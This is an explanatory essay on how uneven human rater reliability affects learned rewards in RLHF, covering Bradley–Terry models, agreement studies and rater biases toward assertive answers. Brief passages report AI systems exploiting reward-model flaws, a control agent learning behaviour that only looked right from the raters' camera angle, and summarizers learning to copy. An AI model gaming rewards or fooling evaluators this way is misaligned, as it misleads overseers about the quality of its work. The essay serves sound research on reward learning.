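# Human rater reliability that varies with task difficulty and its effect on learned rewards

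## How human comparisons become a reward, and what makes a comparison hard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a neural network called the reward model to them, and then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, because most people can still tell which of two answers helps more.

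Raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. A person who rarely errs when comparing two one-line answers to a factual question may do little better than guess when comparing two long proofs or two programs of several hundred lines. The standard formula for fitting a reward model does not account for this difference, so the uneven error can pass into the reward and then into the system that learns from it.

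### From prompt to trained model

The method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

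*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but the pairs are not independent. A contractor who misjudges one of the nine responses can get eight comparisons wrong.

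OpenAI fitted the reward model to these pairs. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. No human took part in the final stage. The language model being trained answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

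The final stage has a brake. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability before this stage began. Training then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − τ · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the reason: without the penalty, the model may drift far from where it started and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of getting better.

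### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater supplies only a choice, and the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. It makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend on the two scores alone:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

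If r stands for true quality, then r(A) − r(B) is the quality gap. The rater picks A half the time when the gap is zero, 73% of the time when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on differences.

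To train the reward model, developers adjust the network so as to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Minimizing the loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula allows for raters sometimes choosing the worse response, and the more often they do, the smaller the fitted gap between the scores. If 88 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is about 2.

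In practice, nobody asks 100 raters about the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with a public chatbot leaderboard, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer its score from similar text elsewhere in the data. One choice is also not enough to estimate how error-prone that comparison was.

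Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a fixed true value, and a rater sees that value plus some personal error, then picks whichever response looks better. For the choices to follow Bradley–Terry, the difference between the two errors must be drawn independently each time from a bell-shaped logistic distribution. That distribution must also be the same for every prompt and response, which is doubtful when some comparisons are harder than others.

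Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The condition still applies because, as Liu and colleagues show, the method's loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### The rationality coefficient and uniform noise

Researchers who want to describe more and less reliable raters add one number to the formula, the rationality coefficient β:

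P(A over B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that the rater picks either option with equal probability when β = 0, and always picks the better one in the limit as β approaches infinity. In Sun and colleagues' terms, β is one divided by the spread of the rater's error. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets β = 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a more principled argument for this form. Suppose we know only that a rater's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Of all the choice rules that fit this fact, the β formula has the maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumption. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. This argument justifies the shape of the curve for a given shortfall, but it gives no reason to think the shortfall is the same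 on every comparison.

Choices alone don't determine β, because doubling β and halving every score leaves each probability unchanged. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) therefore note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β requires some items whose true reward is already known. For the same reason, using a single wrong β for the whole dataset does limited damage to a freely fitted reward model, since it rescales all the scores together and preserves their order. Problems arise when the true β varies between comparisons but the formula uses a single value.

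Most work nevertheless assumes uniform noise, in one of two forms. The commoner is one β for everything. Researchers who simulate raters do this too: *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) sets a β at which about 95% of the artificial answers match the true reward. The other form is a fixed error rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers completely at random 10% of the time, which turns the formula into

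P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, which does not fall to zero however large the gap. Since a random answer is right half the time, assuming that 10% of answers are random is equivalent to assuming a flip probability (ε) of 5%, where ε is the chance that the recorded preference is the reverse of the one the rater intended.

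Under these assumptions, the chance that a rater picks the worse response works out as follows:

| Quality gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 39% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 7% |

The error rate in each column depends only on the gap and falls as the gap widens. Two comparisons with a gap of 2 get the same error rate whether the rater has two lines to read or two hundred. A constant slip rate is a reasonable guess for two-second clips, where the most likely mistake is a lapse of attention, but it is much harder to defend for a mixture of small talk and legal analysis. Giving each rater a separate β only partly helps. Liu and colleagues object that the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Some newer reward models let β vary with the item.

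### Three sources of difficulty

The simplest reason a comparison is hard is that the two responses are close in quality. Raters will split, for example, on two polite emails that differ in one phrase. The Bradley–Terry model handles this case well. It predicts an error rate near one half, and the errors do little harm because the rater who errs has picked something almost as good.

A comparison can also be hard because a response is hard to check, even when the two responses differ greatly in quality. Suppose a rater compares a correct proof with a fluent proof that has a false step on its third page. Only the correct proof has any value, so the formula predicts almost no errors, but a rater who cannot find the false step will make many. Kaufmann and colleagues report such cases from two fields. With language models, raters tended to favor assertive answers over factual ones, since facts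 are hard to verify without outside help. In an earlier control task, an agent learned behavior that looked right only from the raters' camera angle.

Raters may also have no clear criterion. OpenAI's contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the user wanted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Even a clear prompt left room for doubt about priorities. When a user asked for something harmful, OpenAI put helpfulness first in the training data but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of responses could correctly receive opposite labels in the two stages. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider it a general weakness of RLHF that the human judgments behind it usually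 lack explicit criteria.

A comparison can be close, hard to check and unclear all at once, and each of these makes raters disagree. A 55–45 split might mean that the two answers are nearly equal, that they differ greatly but few raters could see it, or that raters fall into two camps with different ideas of what a good answer is. A close comparison needs no remedy, a hard-to-check one needs better checking, and an unclear one needs better instructions. Bradley–Terry treats every split as a small gap between the responses. It therefore misses any rater error beyond what the closeness of the two responses explains, and this extra error causes most of the difficulty with learned rewards.

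### Random error, systematic error, agreement and accuracy

That extra error comes in two forms. We can model the gap a rater perceives as the true gap plus an error. Bradley–Terry requires this error to have the same spread in every comparison and to be centered on zero, and either requirement can fail without the other.

Noise is heteroscedastic if its spread changes from item to item. For example, people who guess weights by hand may miss by a few grams with an apple and by several kilos with a suitcase, but they guess too high about as often as too low. In a comparison, a wider spread means a lower β.

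If the center shifts, the error is systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a famous puzzle as an example. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone.

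Adding raters reduces random error but makes systematic error worse. If each rater has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority vote of 25 raters is right about 85% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time. β can't represent such a bias, because a rater with β at zero chooses at random and a rater with any positive β still favors the better response. It therefore can't describe how people answer the Linda question, which most get wrong.

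For the same reason, agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Two friends can both remember that a shop closes at six when it actually closes at five. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

### Where developers still use human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Lambert describes three others in the November 2026 version of the textbook. For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the answer and reward the model directly. Elsewhere, an AI grader can compare responses, or score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the prompt. Wang and colleagues observe that automatic checks cover only what a verifier can mark as correct.

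Human raters are still used mostly for matters of style, tone and judgment, and to set the ground truth for evaluations. Academic studies find that AI preference labels do about as well as human ones, yet according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. That may be fair as a comparison between the two, but the assertiveness and camera-angle cases suggest that human bias is not low where checking is hard, and people may increasingly be given those comparisons. Some of the work Lambert reviews found the best results from sending most comparisons to an AI grader and the challenging ones to humans. A developer who does this collects fewer human labels, and a larger share of them are on hard comparisons.

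## How far raters agree on easy and hard comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of difficulty on human labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They hired contractors to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. The researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves and counted how often a contractor picked the same summary as a researcher, leaving out pairs on which either was indifferent.

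Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient contractors on the easiest, so the range reflects both the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the rater. The researchers' agreement with one another is a better guide to the effect of difficulty alone. The researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs and about 65% of the hardest.

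Most of these comparisons were close. The hardest were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a summary from a less developed model and one written by the post's author. No summary was longer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so checking one against its post took little work.

When the researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. The increase could mean that one of them pointed out a detail the other had missed, which would make the labels more accurate, or only that one persuaded the other to agree.

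### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can still say something about accuracy, given some assumptions. Suppose two raters each pick the better response with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

Solving for p gives the accuracy that a given level of agreement implies:

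p = ½ + √((agreement − ½) / 2)

| Agreement between two raters | Implied accuracy of each |
|---|---|
| 55% | 66% |
| 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

On this reading, OpenAI's researchers were right about 77% of the time on the hardest pairs and 89% of the time on the easiest. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce both numbers with the same β, using quality gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1, so the smaller gap alone could explain the lower accuracy on the hardest pairs.

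The contractors' labels allow a rough check of the formula. Contractors agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, which implies that each was right 83% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a subset they had labeled heavily, which implies 84%. If all these errors were independent, a majority of three contractors would be right about 92% of the time and would match a researcher on about 79% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 79%. But this check would miss any error that contractors and researchers share, because it doesn't compare their labels with a gold label, meaning a label taken as correct because it comes from a test, a proof or careful expert work.

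The formula also assumes that every comparison in the pool is equally hard. When that is false, it overstates average accuracy. If raters are right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 55% on the other half, their average accuracy is 75%. They will agree on 70.5% of the pool, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. A developer who knows only the overall agreement rate will therefore think the labels are better than they are, and won't know that half of them are close to coin flips.

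Shared errors distort the accuracy estimate more. Suppose each rater is right nine times in ten on 80 of every 100 comparisons, but the other 20 contain a hidden flaw that misleads each rater nine times in ten. Two raters will agree on 82% of the comparisons in each group, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, although the true figure is 74%. The equation always has a second solution, so raters who agree 65% of the time may each be right 77% of the time or 23% of the time. People normally assume the higher number, which is safe enough for Reddit summaries but less safe where raters can't check the content and rely on the same surface cues, such as a confident tone.

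### Experts comparing long work

Reports from deep-research systems are much harder to check than summaries. These AI systems search the literature on a question and write a long answer with citations. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge answers to real questions in computer science. The experts ranked three reports on each question, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set of three. Two experts judged every set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the 600 resulting pairs of reports.

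The 55.0% agreement rate looks worse than it is because Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could add at most 22.5 points. The higher figure makes sense only if these cases received full credit, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs. The formula for two raters and two options also does not apply, because each expert had three possible answers.

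Agreement was also lower when the systems were closer in quality. It was 55.3% when the pair came from the two systems the experts ranked highest, and 73.1% when it came from the systems they ranked highest and lowest. The direction is expected, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Six systems make 15 possible pairings, so each pairing accounts for about 40 of the 600 pairs if the systems appeared equally often. An 18-point difference between two samples of 40 has a margin of error of about 20 points. The comparison is also partly circular, because the same experts' judgments determined which systems ranked best and worst.

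The experts also had different priorities. In a further round, they ranked the reports overall and rated each one on separate qualities. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues also went back to 151 passages where an expert and an AI grader had disagreed about relevance, and showed the expert the grader's reasoning where it was available. The experts stood by their original answer only 15–17% of the time, and otherwise either switched or called the difference subjective. They switched more often on topics near their field than on questions they had written about their own research. Some of the switching may be deference to a fluent explanation, but it suggests that experts remain unsure of many judgments after a single careful reading of a long report.

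Agreement is not much better for other professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a legal memo or an engineering design, which take a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced it. A comparison took over an hour on average, and graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, averaged over tasks of very different difficulty. This is nearly the same as the 72% for OpenAI's contractors, who were comparing summaries of about 35 words. The raw agreement rate has no simple relationship to the length or technicality of the work, partly because professionals bring more skill and time to the harder material.

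*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, also used long professional tasks, with input files such as blueprints, contracts and medical scans. Three experts judged each piece of work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, rather than choosing the better of two pieces. Many of the criteria stated the exact value or property to look for. Across 50 tasks, the experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. The tasks and graders differ from those in GDPval, so the gap between 71% and 99.8% doesn't isolate the effect of the question format. Still, the difficulty of the work itself is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in weighing one merit against another.

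All three experts worked from the same list of criteria, so a wrong expected value on the list could lead them to the same wrong verdict. Singh and colleagues reduced this risk by having a second professional review every task. The accuracy of the verdicts still depends on the few people who wrote and reviewed the criteria, and the 99.8% agreement does not measure how well they did so.

### Texts and conversations that divide raters

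A better test of difficulty would identify the hard items without using the raters' own answers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this with political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Their raters labeled single texts rather than comparing two responses, deciding, for example, whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security issue. Thirteen language models labeled the texts first. For each of two topics, the researchers then gave specialists with doctorates the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. There were two specialists for one topic and three for the other.

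The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that the models found clear and 60% of the time on the contested ones. The three doctoral students who wrote the paper showed the same drop. With so few texts and specialists, either percentage could be off by several points, but a drop of 33 points is large. If every text has a right answer, the formula puts the specialists' accuracy at 96% on the clear texts and 72% on the contested ones. Nakamura and colleagues doubt that every text has one, because they think many of the contested texts support more than one reading.

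Crowd workers, recruited online, showed no such fall in agreement on these two topics. They agreed with one another on 60% of the clear texts and 66% of the contested ones. But they matched the specialists on only 68% of the clear texts, so their higher agreement on contested texts is weak evidence that they found those texts easier. Inattention caused so many errors on the easy items that difficulty could add few more. Over all 14 topics in the study, crowd workers did agree less on the contested texts. Careless raters can therefore hide the effect of difficulty in a small sample, and a developer who looks only at their agreement may conclude that errors are equally common on easy and hard comparisons.

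The same three students, working without discussion, agreed on 99% of labels for whether a campaign message attacked an opponent, but on only 53% for whether a parliamentary speech was emotive. Better instructions can narrow such a gap. For the question of whether advice to a US president discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The same raters coded the same texts both times, so the vague rules had caused much of the disagreement.

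*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors, breaks down rater agreement by subject, length and type of rater. Undergraduates checked whether each student question was scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students with teaching experience then checked whether it showed a particular teaching risk, such as tempting the tutor to give the answer away. Crowd workers with science degrees did a simplified version of the doctoral students' task. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. In each cell, the first number is for single questions and the second is for conversations of five to eight turns.

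| Task and raters | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question sound? (undergraduates) | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Does it show the risk? (doctoral students) | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| Does it show the risk? (crowd workers) | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.64 |

The effect of length is the easiest to interpret, because the task and the type of rater stay fixed. Longer conversations lowered agreement in all nine cases, by 0.03 to 0.06. Hazra and colleagues suggest that raters were unsure at which point in a conversation the risk appeared. Agreement was highest for mathematics every time, perhaps because its problems leave less room for interpretation. The effect of expertise is harder to isolate, because the undergraduates and the doctoral students answered different questions. The doctoral students and the crowd workers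 answered roughly the same question, and average agreement was 0.73 for the doctoral students and 0.68 for the crowd workers. All the raters had passed a qualification test and a practice round that required them to match gold labels at least 80% of the time, which probably narrowed the differences.

### Physicians

The largest body of expert judgments comes from medicine. HealthBench uses health conversations to evaluate AI systems, and physicians decided whether responses met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed about 61,000 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations, nearly all of which had two graders.

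A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. Graders disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation left out information or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed 13.4% of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, which is surprisingly close to the 13.2% for conversations with no marked uncertainty. Physicians seem able to agree on how a response should handle an open medical question, provided they know the patient's situation. However, these categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

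Several plausible signs of difficulty had little relation to disagreement. Longer responses did not produce significantly more disagreement once the analysis controlled for the criterion, and no two medical specialties differed reliably in how much physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from the length and wording of the response and criterion, but scored only 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement peaked on borderline responses, though part of that peak is automatic because the researchers measured quality by the share of physicians who passed a response.

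Differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, so giving each rater a separate β would probably miss most of the variation in such data. The other 82% comes from the individual case and chance. Borgohain and Mariathas describe this remainder as noise, but their model has no term for the case, so the remainder must also include real differences between good and poor responses.

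In a study of breast biopsies, pathologists agreed with expert diagnoses 75% of the time overall and 48% of the time on atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous. In another study, pathologists who saw the same atypical biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Differences in taste or training can't explain this inconsistency, because each pathologist was compared with their own earlier diagnosis.

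Raters with limited expertise can also decline to choose. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", most of them outside that specialty. Agreement among the three was much higher on the other 19, though expertise may not explain the whole difference, because those scenarios may also have been easier. But a developer who drops ties, as OpenAI did when it measured agreement on summaries, will lose some of the clearest evidence that a rater lacked the expertise to judge.

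### Taste and unclear tasks

All the accuracy figures above rest on the assumption that one response is really better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that this assumption is often false in ordinary preference data. They obtained each rater's labels for two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent.

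The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of cases respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about whether and how an AI system should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve style or unclear tasks, and that most reflect individual preference rather than rater error.

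If they are right, raters can often disagree without making any errors. When 60% of people truly prefer the short answer in a pair, two randomly chosen raters who report their own preferences perfectly will agree 52% of the time. The formula will wrongly put each rater's accuracy at 60%, and more careful checking would not raise their agreement.

This objection applies most strongly to the deep-research study, where Hwang and colleagues asked experts to follow their own preferences. It also applies to GDPval, whose graders considered style and formatting along with correctness. It is weaker for the Reddit summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their contractors on common criteria, and the researchers themselves reached 95% agreement through discussion. People with firmly different tastes would not usually converge like that, although they might settle on a convention.

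The results on political texts and medical conversations support the part of the objection about unclear tasks. Raters agreed more on the political texts when the rules were clearer, and physicians disagreed twice as much when context was missing. But physicians still disagreed on about 13% of cases with no marked uncertainty, and taste is a poor explanation for pathologists contradicting themselves. The objection barely applies to the undergraduates in SafeTutors and the experts in MKA, because they answered mostly factual questions.

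A disagreement that seems to come from preference may also come from difficulty. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes in *Diverging Preferences* from their own reading of each pair, and two responses that differ in length may also differ in correctness. A rater who can't judge the content may choose by length instead. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and Zhang and colleagues note that such errors can be hard to detect. Both datasets consist largely of everyday chatbot requests, and the share would presumably be higher for long proofs or legal analysis.

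Standard training makes little use of these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to both datasets and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. The models favored one response about as strongly when raters had diverged as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident overall but did not solve this problem.

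Studies that sample only disagreements also miss errors that all raters share. If every rater prefers a fluent answer with a false step in it, the pair goes into the data as a clear preference, so these studies leave it out.

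## What raters rely on when an answer is hard to check

Raters who can't tell which of two proofs is correct still have to pick one, and they can always see which is longer or more confidently worded. Because they all see these same features, most may choose the wrong proof if it looks better, even without consulting one another.

### How difficulty makes errors systematic

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 2 units. Reading both gives the rater an estimate of this gap that is right on average but has a random error with standard deviation s. The wrong answer is also longer and more confident, and from experience the rater expects an answer that looks like that to be better by 1 unit, give or take 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the most accurate way to combine the two estimates is

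perceived gap = (1 − k) · (estimate from reading) + k · (estimate from appearance), with k = s² / (s² + 1)

The harder the answers are to check, the larger s is and the more weight appearance gets:

| Reading error (s) | Weight on appearance (k) | Chance of choosing correctly from reading alone | Chance when appearance counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 84% |
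| 2 | 80% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 1% |

Random reading error never takes accuracy below 50%, however large it gets, but a misleading appearance can because it pushes every rater in the same direction. When s is 2, each rater is right only 16% of the time.

The rater in this example isn't careless for relying on appearance. If longer and more confident answers are usually better, giving appearance some weight raises accuracy on average, although it lowers accuracy on pairs where the worse answer looks better.

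### Confident and fluent answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI responses and counted how many errors raters found. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some had a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

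| Tone of response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where crowd workers found the fewest. The researchers' figures are imprecise because the samples were small. If they divided the 300 responses evenly among the five styles, each figure is based on about 60 responses, and 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 7 and 15 errors. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Still, the gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is hard to explain unless crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive responses.

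The other two styles varied the complexity of the language, which made little difference. Crowd workers marked 5.1% of simply worded responses and 4.4% of complex ones as factually wrong, so raters don't treat every impressive feature as a sign of truth.

A rater's general impression of a response can also affect their judgment of its factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with a prompt it didn't belong to. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, but this alone doesn't show bias, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Raters also preferred longer responses, up to the point where repetition became a problem.

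Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers and had people and AI graders score them. According to *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), both gave fluent answers with factual errors higher scores than correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored AI answers over three rounds and tended to give higher scores to answers that were dense or had more references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

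### Errors that people miss in technical answers

Programmers should be harder to mislead because they can run code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people with programming experience, nearly all students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. The researchers had already checked the ChatGPT answers, which came from the free version available at the time. Participants had 20 minutes, got through about five questions each, and could search the web and test the code.

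Participants failed to recognize a wrong answer as wrong 39% of the time. They preferred the ChatGPT answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Kabir and colleagues had chosen eight questions, of which ChatGPT got five wrong, so if participants had ignored correctness entirely, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 77% and 63% could easily be chance, but the 77% is no evidence that participants chose ChatGPT's answers for their correctness.

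In interviews, seven of the 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study blamed their mistakes on explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. But the study found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, though 12 people are too few to rule out a link.

Specialists have similar trouble with long reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists to check statements from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with test claims hidden among the statements. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims had a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have earned 80% under simple true-or-false scoring. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected every true claim,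 they must have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

### How raters read two responses

Raters may also miss errors because they don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 online participants read while comparing responses. They took 1,000 pairs from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, leaving out the longest tenth. Each participant judged ten pairs, so three people judged each pair. Participants had to move the mouse over the blurred text to read it, which let the researchers record what each person read, in what order and for how long. They named the resulting dataset PreferRead.

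Participants skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially in the one they later rejected. Many seem to have decided partway through. Responses averaged only about 136 words, and the tendency may well be stronger in long ones, where a mistake near the end is already easy to miss.

Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last. This suggests they were confirming a choice more than testing it.

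De Langis and colleagues then compared raters who agreed about a pair with raters who disagreed:

- Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed.
- Switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among raters who disagreed.
- Raters who disagreed moved between sections of the text slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42) and read about 7% more slowly.
- The share of words read was almost the same, at 58% for raters who agreed and 57% for those who disagreed.

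These are correlations, and the differences in path and speed are small. Raters probably read more slowly and disagree more when two answers are close in quality. If so, the difficulty of the comparison causes both, and hurrying raters would not make them agree. Reading times might still help a developer decide which labels to trust less.

The results on re-reading and path length seem to conflict, since going back to a response also makes the path longer. De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as careful review and repeated switching as indecision. Both results could be true if raters who agree tend to go back once and those who disagree go back several times.

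The study had no gold labels, so it can't show which reading habits make raters more accurate. Because the share of words read was similar, De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but their comparison measures only agreement.

### The summarizers that learned to copy

Raters' shortcuts may have shaped one of the first language models trained on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each kind of text, they collected about 60,000 judgments in which a rater picked the best of four summaries.

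The trained models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary on 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

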